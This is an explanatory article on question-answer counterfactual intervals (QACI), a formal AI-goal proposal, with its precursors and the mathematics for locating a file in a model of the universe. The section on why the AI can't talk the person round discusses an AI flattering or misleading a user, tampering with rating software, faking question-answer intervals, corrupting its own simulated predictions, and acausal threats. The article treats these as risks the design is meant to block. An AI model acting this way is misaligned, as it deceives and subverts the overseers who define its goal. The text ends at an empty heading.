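# Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI): defining an AI's goal by what a person would have answered

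## What is QACI, and which ideas does it build on?

Question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), is a proposal for giving a very capable AI a goal that is good for people, without anyone first writing down what is good for people. A computer produces a large file of random bits. A person opens the file, spends perhaps a day with it, and saves a second file as an answer. The random file almost certainly exists nowhere else, so a mathematical definition can use it to single out this exchange. The real answer hardly matters, because the first file is gibberish. The AI's goal depends instead on what the person would have answered if the file had held a question about how the AI should act. A day is too short to settle that, so the imagined answer may consist of notes that the same person finds in the file on another imagined day, and so on for as long as the work takes.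 The chain ends in a function that scores the AI's possible actions, and the AI takes the action it expects to score highest.

The imagined days never happen, so the AI has to estimate how they would have gone, in as much detail as it can. Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher (someone who works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), devised the scheme in 2022. Nobody has built or tested it, so every claim about what it would do is inferred from the design.

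### A goal as something to maximise

In the literature that QACI belongs to, a goal is a function that assigns numbers, and pursuing the goal means looking for the option with the highest number. The usual form is a utility function U, which rates whole outcomes. An agent that is unsure what an action *a* will lead to weighs each possible outcome *w* by its probability and adds up:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

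QACI's formula ends in an action-scoring function, which gives each available action a number from 0 to 1 without rating outcomes. If three actions score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the AI should return the second.

The function may give high scores to terrible actions, or the AI may fail to maximise a good function. In a dialogue in which fictional scientists work the plan out at a whiteboard, Leake treats these as separate problems and proposes solving each on the assumption that the other has been solved, so that the two solutions will fit together. People in the field often call the problems outer and inner alignment. Leake dislikes the term "inner alignment" because it now covers too many things, and asks only for an AI that does its best to find a good answer to a mathematical problem. QACI addresses the first problem and assumes a solution to the second.

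The division makes the work tractable, but it hides the risk that a goal that is excellent for a perfect maximiser might be dangerous for an AI that makes poor guesses about it. At some point, the two halves have to be considered together.

### Pointing at values instead of listing them

Human values are complicated, and attempts to write them down in full as a utility function tend to leave out something important. The alternative is a pointer, a definition that picks something out without stating its contents. For example, "the oldest person in Norway" picks out one individual even if the speaker doesn't know who that is.

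The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the use of pointers for an AI's values *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry describes it as specifying those values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Such a pointer can be correct even if its author is badly wrong about ethics, as long as the process it points to would correct the errors.

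Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, worked out the best-known version in 2004 and called it *coherent extrapolated volition*. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want with more knowledge, more time to think and a better understanding of themselves. In one of his examples, a man chooses box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense Yudkowsky cared about, the man wants box B. "Coherent" refers to extending the idea from one person to humanity. The AI should act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

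Yudkowsky wrote his proposal in English, and a phrase like "with more knowledge" doesn't specify which knowledge, in what order it is acquired, or from whom. QACI replaces the phrase with a procedure. Nobody has to define correct extrapolation in advance, because the person in the imagined days can work out what it would consist of and write down the result. Orthogonal, the research group that Leake founded, therefore files some of its posts under the heading of QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition, or of the "long reflection", an extended deliberation about what is valuable that comes before any irreversible choice. QACI differs in starting from whoever was sitting at the computer, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate everyone's volition.

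### Bits, simplicity and counterfactuals

The mathematics of QACI uses bitstrings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. Any computer file is a bitstring. Leake and Persson, whose formalisation is the fullest statement of the scheme, give "return a good scoring of actions" as an example of a first question. In ASCII, the standard code for plain English text, its 32 characters take up eight bits each, or 256 bits in total. Zeros then pad the message to the length of the original random file.

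Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how simple a bitstring is. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program can do much better than contain the whole sequence.

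A *simplicity prior* turns this measure into a weighting over possibilities. In its basic form it gives x a weight proportional to

2^(−K(x))

so that each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, and a hypothesis that is ten bits simpler than its rival counts 1,024 times as much. Leake and Persson require a weighting of this kind that never falls to zero and adds up to 1 over all the possibilities. They also want it to charge for repeated information only once: a pair made up of the same long file twice should be barely more complex than the file alone.

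The value of K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, however long the string. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so although a goal that contains K is precisely defined, the AI can't evaluate it exactly and has to estimate.

QACI needs such a prior because its definition has to pick out our universe, and a file in it, from all the universes that a computer program could describe. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned against using simplicity to define a particular human. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of the person's behaviour will essentially be a description of the universe, and we will have learned nothing about the person alone. This is less of a problem for QACI because it doesn't try to isolate the person. It starts with the universe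 and looks for the file inside it. The abstract also raises the possibility that another agent is simulating the human, and this problem does apply to QACI.

The last idea QACI builds on is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. *What is a Counterfactual*, an elementary introduction, uses a guessing game in which a player wins by coming within 1 of a hidden number. If the number was 5 and the player guessed 3 and lost, we can ask whether a guess of 4 would have won. We keep the hidden number at 5, change the guess to 4 and apply the rules again, and find that it would have. This differs from asking how often people who guess 4 win, because it concerns one particular round, with everything except the guess held fixed. QACI does the same with a day in a person's life. It keeps the person, the room and the date the same, changes the bits of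 one file, and runs the world forward to the person's answer. Much of the difficulty of the formal version comes from deciding what to hold fixed, because physics doesn't specify it.

### Christiano's hypothetical human with an unlimited computer

QACI's closest predecessor was published ten years earlier. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

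His summary *formalizing value extrapolation* describes the idea as taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. The definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, specified as the model that an exhaustive search would find to explain a large amount of collected neuroimaging data. Many models will fit any finite set of scans, so a definition like this also needs a rule for choosing among them. The natural choice is a universal prior, meaning a simplicity prior over all programs. T is an idealised computer with no limits on time or memory. The hypothetical person uses T for as long as they like, perhaps creating colleagues and simulating whole societies, and the process eventually outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number high.

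Readers on the forum LessWrong found several weak points, one of which bears directly on QACI. A commenter suggested replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then start with a search for the data that has this fingerprint. This would leave the goal unchanged, but an AI that had only the definition could no longer work out anything about the person, not even that torturing people would probably score badly. So a goal can be precise and still give the AI no usable guidance. The reply in the thread was that the AI need not rely on the formula alone, because it could work out what the definition refers to and then watch people or ask them.

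It would be hard to call that a full answer, because the AI has to connect the formula to the world before it can ask anyone a question.

QACI is in the same position, because a random file contains no more information about the person who opened it than a hash does. Its designers therefore add two very large data files to the definition, containing material such as a copy of Wikipedia and an explanation of the plan, so that the AI has something to connect the formula to.

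Other readers worried that someone alone with an infinite computer might go mad, become resentful, or spend eternity on amusements. The reply was that the person could begin by building a pleasant environment and some company. This is true, but each such choice makes them less like anyone we know.

QACI doesn't need the brain scan or the strange environment. The person in an imagined day has a body, a desk and a world outside the window, and differs from the real person only because of the file's contents and their consequences. This makes QACI more plausible, at least for the first link of the chain. However, the definition now has to contain a model of the whole universe and a method for finding a file in it.

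Christiano also considered scoring actions instead of worlds, the form that QACI later took. His *Indirect decision theory* leaves open whether this is a satisfactory substitute for maximising the expected utility of outcomes.

### Kosoy's PreDCA

The more immediate inspiration was Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), a protocol by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. The AI has to work out who its user is and what that user wants, and then help. *PreDCA*, a written overview of her talk, lays out the steps.

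The first is a measure of how good an agent G is at satisfying a utility function U. Compare the policy that G really follows, G\*, with policies π drawn at random:

g(G | U) = −log Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G\*) ]

If only one random policy in 1,024 can match the agent's policy, g is 10, using logarithms to base 2. The probability that G has the utility function U is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), which favours simple functions that the agent serves well. Suppose one candidate has g = 30 and K = 100, and another has g = 50 and K = 140. The second fits the agent's behaviour better, but the first is about a million times more likely, because its weight is 2^(−70) and the second's is 2^(−90). Without the penalty for complexity, a table would count as a very capable agent, because it perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly the table it is.

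Next, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It keeps those that were causally close to it at startup and whose g lies in the human range, which should exclude superintelligent impostors. Finally, it combines the utility functions of the remaining candidates and maximises the result. The user is defined as the person as they were before the AI started, so the AI gains nothing by changing the person's mind later.

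QACI keeps that last feature but drops the inference of goals. Leake doubted that anyone could predict whether the mathematics would capture the part of the user's mind whose wishes we would want an AI to follow. This doubt seems reasonable because people act from habit, fatigue and error, and a formula that infers goals from behaviour has to separate these from what people value. In QACI, the AI locates data, which either match the file or do not, and the person writes down what should happen. The person can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which they could not do with an inferred utility function, but they might still write something unwise.

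### How the proposal developed

- April 2012: Christiano publishes his formalisation of indirect normativity.
- 2022: Leake publishes the first QACI post, with the random file, the day-long interval and several suggestions for using the answers.
- Following posts: one takes up "blob location", the problem of finding the file in a mathematical description of the world. Another, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, proposes that a single decision by the AI is enough, since the decision can be to run the AI again with different inputs.
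- Spring 2023: Leake, in *orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, announces a European non-profit with QACI as its foremost agenda. On 5 May carado (2023), in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a post under Leake's forum name, calls the announcement recent and QACI the group's best candidate for a formal goal.
- Later in 2023: Leake and Julia Persson publish the full formalisation, together with the companion dialogue.

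The first post left open how the answers would guide the AI. They might produce a fixed utility function, or the AI might consult the imagined person at every decision. The 2023 formalisation specifies an AI that outputs one action and halts, and the imagined person supplies the scores.

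## How does a single question-answer interval work?

The physical part of QACI takes place at one desk, before the AI starts. In an early illustration of the scheme, a user named Cindy runs two programs in turn.

1. The first program collects noise from Cindy's webcam, and perhaps from other sources, until it has one gigabyte of random data. It saves this as the question file and opens it on her screen as plain text.
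2. Cindy reads the file and has a day to respond.
3. She saves a second file, the answer.
4. The second program, which has done nothing until now, starts the AI and gives it its goal.

In the later dialogue, Leake suggests an interval of about a week instead of a day. Other variants use many intervals, or several people who work on the answer together. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson use two observation files. The first exists before the question file, and the second comes after the question file but before the launch.

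### Why the real question is noise

The file has to be unique, which an ordinary English question might not be. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000 possible files of that size. However, random data doesn't give Cindy a question to answer.

The answer she actually saves has mattered less as the scheme developed. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the AI receives both the real question and the real answer, and the answer helps show where and how to find Cindy's replies. Leake and Persson's formula no longer contains the real answer. It uses a signature to identify answers, an extra string of bits that the procedure attaches to whatever she writes. In Leake's dialogue, the user has to produce an answer file only if the question file doesn't look random.

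The question-answer exchange serves only to identify the person, room and time that the AI's goal refers to. One early reader objected that a single exchange about gibberish would teach an AI almost nothing about how a person thinks. That would be a serious flaw if the exchange were training data, but the AI can learn about the person by other means.

### What to do with a readable file

The goal depends on what Cindy would have written, so the scheme relies on how she would react to a file she will almost certainly never see. She needs to decide in advance how to respond. If the file is gibberish, she can save anything and carry on. If it contains a question, she should drop everything else and answer it as well as she can.

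Suppose the file begins "what should the utility function be?", as in the early illustration. That is 36 characters, or 288 bits, so a random file would begin this way with a probability of 2^(−288). Spaces fill the rest of the gigabyte, and the chance of getting the whole file by luck is 2^(−8,000,000,000). Cindy can therefore rule out luck. A bug, a colleague's prank, or the possibility that she is the imagined Cindy, living through a day that an AI is trying to predict, would all be far better explanations. She doesn't have to decide between them, because she only wastes a day if it's a bug or a prank, and her answer helps to determine what a very powerful AI will do if she is the imagined Cindy.

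This only works if she understands the whole plan before she sits down, because a user who knew nothing about it would probably report a fault with the computer.

Understanding the plan also has a drawback, because it lets her work out that she may not be real in the usual sense. A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether the user might go crazy on realising this. Another replies that someone in an imagined world should try to influence the world where it is being imagined, since more depends on that one, and that the natural way to do so is to cooperate with the task. This second character adds that some people understand the point well enough to act on it, and claims to be one of them.

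It is hard to know how much weight to give such a claim, because people are not always good at predicting how they will behave under much more ordinary stress. Cindy could rehearse with a readable file, but if she knows that rehearsals happen, she can reassure herself that this is one, and we learn less about how she would react without that reassurance.

### From the question to an answer

In the real world, Cindy sees a screen of gibberish, saves a reply nobody needs, and starts the second program. The AI's goal now refers to a counterfactual version of the same day.

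In that version the file contains the 36 characters and 999,999,964 spaces. Cindy sees one line of English at the top of an otherwise blank document. She recognises the situation and begins to work. Her answer has to be a mathematical expression, since the AI won't interpret any prose she writes, but the expression doesn't have to be a finished utility function. After a day she probably has only some first ideas, so she writes an expression whose value depends on what she would answer if she opened the file and found those ideas in it, which is how one interval leads to the next. She saves the file, and the interval is over. Whatever that expression evaluates to is the function that the AI should maximise. (The later versions request a scoring of actions instead, but the interval works in the same way.)

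The AI has to predict what Cindy would have saved, and the difficulty depends on the question. If the file had said "What is 17 × 23? Reply in digits", the AI could predict "391" knowing only that she can multiply and is willing to follow instructions. To predict her first ideas about human values, it would need to know a lot about her and might have to simulate her thinking in detail. The scheme doesn't prescribe a prediction method, but an AI that pursues the goal competently should use its computing power where a better prediction would make the most difference to its choice.

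### What the counterfactual holds fixed

The content of the question file corresponds to the guess in the guessing game, because it changes while the rest of the world starts out the same.

Take a world so small that twelve bits describe it completely:

0110 **1011** 0010

The file is the middle group. To change it, we separate the world into the file, 1011, and everything else, 0110 \_\_\_\_ 0010. Then we put another file of four bits, say 0001, into the gap:

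0110 **0001** 0010

Finally, we apply the laws of this small world to the new state to see what happens. QACI does the same with a complete description of our universe. The replacement must be exactly as long as the original because, as Leake and Persson point out, talking about replacing bits would make little sense if the number of bits changed.

"Everything else" stays the same only at the moment of the replacement. A different file changes what the screen shows, so Cindy reads something else and spends the day thinking instead of going to lunch. By the evening many things have changed, and all of these changes are legitimate parts of the counterfactual. But the counterfactual must keep the state of the world as it was when the file appeared, including Cindy's memories, character and knowledge of the plan.

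In a real universe, the file is not cleanly separated from everything else. A procedure that swaps the file's bits correctly could also replace Cindy with somebody else, and checking that the new file is in place would not detect this. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to procedures whose altered worlds share more of their past with the real one. A world with a different person at the desk usually needs a different history, so it should count for less.

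The formula doesn't specify a day or a week either. It runs the altered world forward and finds the answer file that appears soonest. How long that takes depends on Cindy and whoever designed the procedure. If she finished after ten minutes, the interval would be ten minutes long.

A reader of the original proposal asked whether counterfactuals are defined well enough for this use, since strange counterfactuals would presumably make the AI behave strangely. The reply was that the definition might be wrong but would not be vague, because a formula for replacing the file picks out some altered world, even if nobody intended that one. The reader suggested that an AI could instead remain uncertain about which kind of counterfactual to use, and let its view depend on how people would want it to reason. The response was that if the formula is correct, accuracy should be enough.

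A precise formula guarantees the AI a definite target, but that target will be Cindy's answer, rather than garbage produced by a clumsy replacement, only if the formula is right before the launch. An AI that maximises the formula as written would have no reason to correct it.

### Random files and determined files

The source of the file partly determines how strange the counterfactual is. Suppose each bit comes from a quantum event, such as the arrival of single photons at a light sensor. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of such an event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. In some branch, then, the webcam noise spelled out the English question. Replacing the file means finding that branch and looking at what Cindy does there.

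That branch obeys the laws of physics and shares our history up to the moment when the program collected the noise. Its probability is extremely low, but no lower than that of the branch with the file Cindy really got, because every sequence of eight billion fair random bits is equally likely.

If earlier events fully determined the bits, there is no nearby branch to look for. The AI's code is a good example, since programmers wrote it for reasons and it would hardly have come out differently by chance. The only option is then to edit the description of the world, changing the bits and leaving everything else alone. As a result, the new bits don't follow from the edited world's past. For example, if an ordinary pseudorandom generator had produced the question file from a starting number, or seed, Cindy could run the generator again in the edited world and find that the same seed gives a different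 file.

For the branch reading to work, the first program needs eight billion bits of fresh quantum noise to fill the gigabyte file. If an algorithm stretched 256 random bits to a gigabyte instead, the file would look just as random, but there would be at most 2^256 possible files, and almost certainly none of them would contain a readable question.

The weighting by Leake and Persson appears to favour branches over edits, because it compares the pasts of two states of the world, and a state that the laws never produce has no past. That would suit a truly random question file well, but the choice of noise source might then determine whether the formula finds any usable counterfactual.

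### Why the AI can't talk the person round

An AI that asks a living user to rate its plans, and tries to get high ratings, could do so by coming up with excellent plans. It could also flatter the user, mislead them about the consequences, or tamper with the program that records the ratings, and any of these might be easier for a capable AI. In Leake's dialogue, one character raises this objection as soon as another proposes that a person's answers should guide the AI.

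The reply relies on the order of events, as it does in PreDCA. Cindy's interval is over before the AI starts, so nothing the AI does can change her mind. This fixes the values she starts from, though she can still revise them as she deliberates.

The formula has to contain this restriction explicitly. If it accepted question-answer intervals from any period, an AI could create many fake ones after its launch that are easy to find and have convenient answers. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists this as a way the plan could fail and proposes strongly preferring intervals that are among the AI's causes. In the dialogue, Leake suggests identifying the AI by a further file and requiring that this file come causally after the user's answer. Leake and Persson's version uses the second observation file for this purpose and requires it to come after the question.

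An AI might still influence an imagined person by choosing what to ask, such as the sentence most likely to unsettle Cindy or trick her into a useful reply. QACI prevents this by fixing the first question in advance. Leake's example is "please produce an action that saves the world". Any later questions come from the answers the person has already given.

An AI gains nothing by tampering with its own prediction of the answer. Suppose it simulates Cindy's day and finds that her answer would give action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.3. B is less work, so the AI alters the simulation until the simulated Cindy gives B a score of 1. The goal refers to what Cindy would really have answered, so B still scores 0.3, and the AI now has a false belief about it. Similarly, someone who has to name the millionth digit of pi can't change it by wanting it to be 7. Leake makes the scoring function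 deterministic mathematics with no input from the AI, so its result is settled from the start.

The argument holds only if the AI cares about the true score. If training taught it to maximise its own estimate of the score instead, altering the simulation would be an effective strategy. QACI assumes a solution to this problem.

The argument removes the AI's reason to change Cindy's opinions, because what she says after the launch is only evidence about what she would have said before it, and manipulating her would spoil that evidence. But it doesn't remove the AI's reason to collect evidence in ways she would hate. In the early illustration, the AI scans her brain. Whether it would ask first depends on how soon it works out that she would probably want to be asked.

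While the imagined world runs forward for a day or a week, someone else might also launch a dangerous AI that takes control of the answer file. Leake lists protection against this as work still to be done. Taking the earliest answer helps, but a longer interval gives Cindy more time to think and also more time for such an accident to happen.

The original proposal claims that the AI can't manipulate the user except through acausal influence, which works without any chain of cause and effect and can arise when one agent predicts another. Suppose Cindy, during her imagined day, tries to predict what the AI will do once it starts. If she predicts it well, her answer depends on how the AI makes decisions, even though no signal travels back in time. If she expected it to do something terrible unless she made a concession, she might make the concession, and an AI that foresaw this could have a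 reason to be the kind of AI she would expect to carry out the threat. With a day and an ordinary computer, she could hardly predict a superintelligence in enough detail for this to matter much. The risk is greater once the intervals are chained together, because her answers can then use much more computing power.

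## How can a file be located in a mathematical description of the universe?

Before anyone can swap the bits of Cindy's file, the definition has to locate the file. A formal goal can't contain the words "the file on Cindy's computer", and no theory of physics has a term for files. QACI therefore searches every universe that a computer could run for places that hold exactly the right bits. Leake and Persson call the function that does this Loc.

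A definition could point to a physical object instead. carado considers gliders, strawberries and diamonds, and argues that all of them are very complicated to point to in a way that would still work if our picture of physics changed. A definition of "diamond" in terms of carbon atoms is useless if the basic description of the universe doesn't mention atoms. A string of bits depends less on such details, because it is the same string on a magnetic disk, in a memory chip or in a row of pebbles. Something still has to translate physics into bits, so part of the difficulty moves into the translation. But the result can be tested exactly, by checking whether the bits match the file.

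The first example in Leake's dialogue is the Game of Life, a toy universe on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A world-state is the set of positions of all the live cells, and a locating program takes the whole grid and returns a string of bits. The file might be stored in a row of cells, with a live cell for each 1, or in a stream of gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid, with gaps for the 0s.

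The characters first try to collect every program that returns the file when given the grid as input. This doesn't help because such programs exist for any grid, including one that ignores the grid and prints the file from its own code. They then weight the programs by simplicity, so that a program gets more weight if it finds the file's complexity in the world than if its own code contains that complexity. The total weight of the successful programs measures how easily the file can be found in that world. The rest of Loc refines this idea.

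### A universe as a computation

In place of the grid, Leake and Persson use a general model with three parts:

- a countable set Ω of world-states, where "countable" means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- a weighting over initial world-states, each written α, which contain both the starting conditions of a universe and the rules by which it runs;
- a forward rule, which takes a world-state and gives weights to the world-states in its future.

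The weights in such a distribution may add up to less than 1. The forward rule's weights add up to exactly 1 when it starts from α, but in Loc the shortfall will reflect how hard the file was to find.

To make this concrete, they sketch a universal quantum Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine has a tape of 0s and 1s and a head that reads a cell, writes to it and moves, one step at a time. A universal one can run any program written on its tape. The quantum version can be in many configurations at once, each with its own weight. Each configuration is one world-state, made up of the tape's contents, the machine's internal state and the head's position. In a quantum universe like ours, the configurations correspond to the branches of the many-worlds interpretation.

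The starting tape determines which universe the machine runs. The tape encodes a binary number m, and its weight is proportional to 1/(m + 1)². A tape with 1s at positions 0 and 2 encodes 1 + 4 = 5, so its weight is proportional to 1/36. Each additional bit roughly doubles m and divides the weight by about four, so a universe with an L-bit description gets a weight of about 2^(−2L). Because the machine is universal, some tape with a weight above zero describes our own physics, provided a quantum computer can run it.

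The forward rule uses s(k, ω), the weight of world-state ω after k steps from α. The extent to which ω₂ lies in the future of ω₁ is

c · Σ w(k₁) · w(k₂) · s(k₁, ω₁) · s(k₁ + k₂, ω₂)

where the sum runs over all step counts k₁ and k₂, w(k) is proportional to 1/(k + 1)², and c is a constant that makes the total come out right.

This formula looks too loose for its purpose. Suppose that a universe splits at its first step into branches A and B, each with a weight of one half, and that A then becomes A′ while B becomes B′. Only A′ should count as being in the future of A. But the formula only checks that A appears at one step and the other state at a later one, so A′ and B′ get the same weight. Applied to QACI, it would look for Cindy's answer to the English question in every later branch, including those in which she saw gibberish. Restarting the machine from ω₁ and then checking whether ω₂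 appears would be closer to the intention. According to the dialogue, Leake isn't very confident in this part of the mathematics.

### Why the weight falls with the square of the step

The weights in this model are called "realityfluid". A character in the dialogue explains it as a fixed amount of realness, typically one unit, spread across everything that might exist. It behaves like probability but is supposed to measure what is real rather than what anyone believes. An infinite total would make comparisons meaningless, so the weights have to shrink as the computation goes on.

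Halving the weight at each step is the obvious choice, and the weights add up to 1, but later moments get exponentially little weight. A second character, the inventor of the scheme, objects on philosophical grounds and hands a colleague Scott Aaronson's paper *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In her view, one can really produce a result that takes a polynomial amount of computation (bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size), while getting one that takes an exponential amount is like magic. She therefore thinks that anything exponentially unlikely should count as not existing, and that our own late moment in the universe shouldn't be that unlikely. Weighting step k by 1/k² also gives a finite sum, but the weights fall much more slowly. Step one billion gets a millionth of the weight of step one million. With halving, that fraction would have about 300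 million zeros after the decimal point.

She gives the same reason for making the machine quantum. Unless ordinary computers can efficiently do everything that quantum computers can, an ordinary machine might need an exponential amount of computation to run a universe like ours, which would then have almost no weight.

Her colleague asks why the exponent should be 2 and not 1.01 or 37. She concedes that those would work too, but says one has to pick something and 2 is simple. He also asks how discrete steps can represent a physics of real numbers. She proposes running the universe for one step with one binary digit of precision, then for two steps with two digits, and so on, until any finite stretch of history is indistinguishable from the exact version. When another character asks whether the mathematics could be fixed if this whole picture were wrong, she says only that it would depend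 on how it was wrong.

One reader thought that Occam's razor was a poor mathematical justification for 1/k², and found it odd to connect efficient computation with being real. The reader also asked why it would be strange for a universe to be hard to simulate, and whether the argument assumed that whatever exists must be computable.

Another reader rejected realityfluid altogether. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a number, the Born measure, which matches how often experimenters see each kind of result. This reader argued that all the branches might be equally real, and that basing expectations on the Born measure is rational only for someone who already cares about having a high Born measure. The reply was that if how real something is isn't the same as how strongly we should expect to observe it, it is hard to see how we could ever determine how real it is.

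QACI doesn't depend on whether realness comes in degrees. It requires weights with a finite sum, and an AI could use them whatever they mean. The choice of weights matters more than their meaning, because a different rule would give the AI's actions different scores. The argument for this particular rule is weak, but the argument against exponential decay is stronger, and the arithmetic of locating a file independently supports it.

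### Taking a world apart and putting it back together

In a world-state ω, Loc looks for a pair of programs. The first, f, splits ω into a blob and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau):

f(ω) = (b, τ)

The second function, g, takes any blob b′ of the same length as b, along with the same τ, and builds a world-state g(b′, τ). If b is the real question file and b′ contains the English question, g should return the world in which Cindy sees the English question.

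For example, the world could be the four bits 1011 and the blob 10. The natural f returns the first two bits as the blob and the last two as the remainder, so τ is 11. The natural g puts a blob in front of τ, so inserting 01 gives 0111, and inserting 10 gives back 1011.

What should count as a correct g? The characters in Leake's dialogue first require only that g(b, τ) return the original world. This says nothing about other blobs, which are the ones that matter for counterfactuals. Nobody can write down in advance what g(b′, τ) should equal, because that altered world is the very thing they are trying to define. They require instead that f can undo whatever g has done. For every blob b″ of the right length,

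f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ)

In the four-bit world, f correctly splits 0111 into 01 and 11. When a character asks whether this round-trip condition is circular, the inventor answers "yes and no" and admits that the condition may leave f and g too much freedom.

It leaves a lot, even with only four bits. The table compares the natural pair with two others. The forgetful f returns the first two bits and discards the rest, and its g always adds 00. The keyed f reads the last two bits, 11, flips the second to get 10, and treats the first two bits as the remainder. Its g reverses these steps.

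| Pair | Blob found in 1011 | τ | World after inserting 01 | World after inserting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | 11 | 0111 | 1011 |
| Forgetful | 10 | (empty) | 0100 | 1000 |
| Keyed | 10 | 10 | 1000 | 1011 |

All three pairs pass the round-trip test for all four possible blobs. The forgetful pair doesn't restore the original world even when given the original blob. With Cindy's file, such a pair could insert the question correctly into a universe with nobody in it to read it. The characters' first condition would have excluded this pair, but the final formula drops it. Leake and Persson still rely on that condition when they say that inserting the factual blob gives the factual world-state. It would be easy to add back as the line g(b, τ) = ω.

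It wouldn't be enough, though, because a more elaborate g could restore the original world for the original blob and scramble τ for every other blob, as long as f could unscramble it. The keyed pair raises a different problem, since it locates the file somewhere nobody stored it.

*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes an earlier version of the idea, which split whole universes, represented as programs that run forever, rather than a universe at one moment. The post says that the extracting function would return garbage in the great majority of other worlds, but that the correct cases would hopefully add up to a signal stronger than the noise. Another concern in the post is that accidental details of how the Turing machines are encoded could dominate the result. The 2023 version requires a perfect round trip in every altered world, which removes some of the garbage, but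 it still relies on the good pairs outweighing the bad ones.

### Charging for length and for time

The simplicity prior is the main defence against contrived pairs. In the version that Leake and Persson suggest, an object x gets a contribution from every program i that prints it after t steps, in proportion to

1 / (2^|i| · (t + 1))²

where |i| is the length of the program in bits. The basic prior halves the weight for each extra bit, and this one quarters it because of the square. Squaring also keeps the total finite. There are 2^L programs of length L, and at 2^(−2L) each they contribute 2^(−L) together. Without the square, every length would contribute the same amount and the sum would never stop growing.

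The prior applies to f and g as a pair, so it counts the information they share only once. Both programs must encode how a memory chip stores bits and how physics represents the chip. If that information takes 500 bits, counting it separately for each program would reduce the weight of a genuine pair by another factor of 2^1,000, which would favor contrived pairs that need no information about memory chips.

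The remainder τ is not penalized. It has to contain the rest of the universe, so any penalty for its length would overwhelm all the other terms. Not penalizing τ allows less freedom than it seems to, because f and ω together determine it.

The prior penalizes the time a computer needs to print the code of f and g, but not the time needed to run it. A short program can run for an extremely long time. It could search through endless ways of decoding a world-state, or do a calculation that should have happened in the world. The second possibility matters because Cindy's answers carry signatures that are deliberately slow to compute, and an f with unlimited time could compute a signature for an answer she never wrote.

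Loc therefore divides by a running time, R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, g(b′, τ)), which is the number of steps g takes to build the altered world plus the number f takes to split it again. This penalty has to be mild, because even an f that works as intended must process a description of the entire universe. A program that runs a thousand times longer is penalized only by a factor of a thousand, about as much as for five extra bits of code under the squared prior.

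### Preferring worlds with the same history

Simplicity and speed don't stop g from replacing Cindy. For that, Leake and Persson use a factor called SimilarPasts, which compares the factual world-state ω with the altered one, ω′:

SimilarPasts(ω, ω′) = Σ F(α, p) · F(p, ω) · F(p, ω′)

Here F(x, y) is the extent to which y lies in the future of x, and the sum runs over all possible past world-states p. A past adds to the total only if it leads to both worlds, because otherwise at least one of the factors is zero.

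A world in which somebody else got Cindy's job ten years ago should therefore get a lower value than one that diverged from ours only when her webcam recorded the noise. The factor also counts against the g that scrambles the rest of the world, because it would usually produce states with no plausible connection to our past.

With the published forward rule, however, the factor can't do this job, because the rule doesn't check whether a later state descends from an earlier one. If two altered worlds appear at the same step and have the same weight, SimilarPasts gives them the same value, regardless of how much history they share with ours. The repair is again to restart the machine from the earlier state. Until someone makes that change, the sketched physics doesn't provide the protection against replacing Cindy that the formula is meant to give.

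Loc averages this factor over every possible replacement blob, almost all of which are gibberish. A pair gets a high average only if it leaves the rest of the world unchanged for most blobs. Any one blob barely affects the average, so a pair that treated a single English sentence differently from all other strings would score almost as high. Such a pair would need extra code to recognise the sentence, so only the simplicity prior counts against it.

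### What separate searches can share

Besides the question file, QACI has to locate the answer and two observation files, which help to identify our world. If each search chose its f and g independently, the formula would count the complexity of the same knowledge of physics and computers every time. It also wouldn't favor using the same method for each search, so it might find the question in a memory chip and the answer in some accidental pattern of air molecules.

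The shared location prior ξ (xi) addresses both problems. It is a string of bits that all the searches can use, and the formula penalizes it only once. Leake and Persson suggest that it might describe how to extract the contents of a particular laptop's memory from physics. Each search would then only need to add a date and a range of memory.

Suppose that the extraction method takes 1,000 bits and each search's date and range together take 100. Four independent searches then take 4,400 bits, while four searches with a shared ξ take 1,400. Under the squared prior, sharing multiplies the weight of the honest combination by 2^6,000.

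One character in Leake's dialogue suggests also letting the searches use the observation files, since these contain so much information about our world. The inventor refuses, because f could then return an observation file as a constant, without penalty and without finding it anywhere. The string ξ doesn't create this problem, because although it could contain a copy of a file, the formula would penalize every bit of that copy.

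### The complete formula

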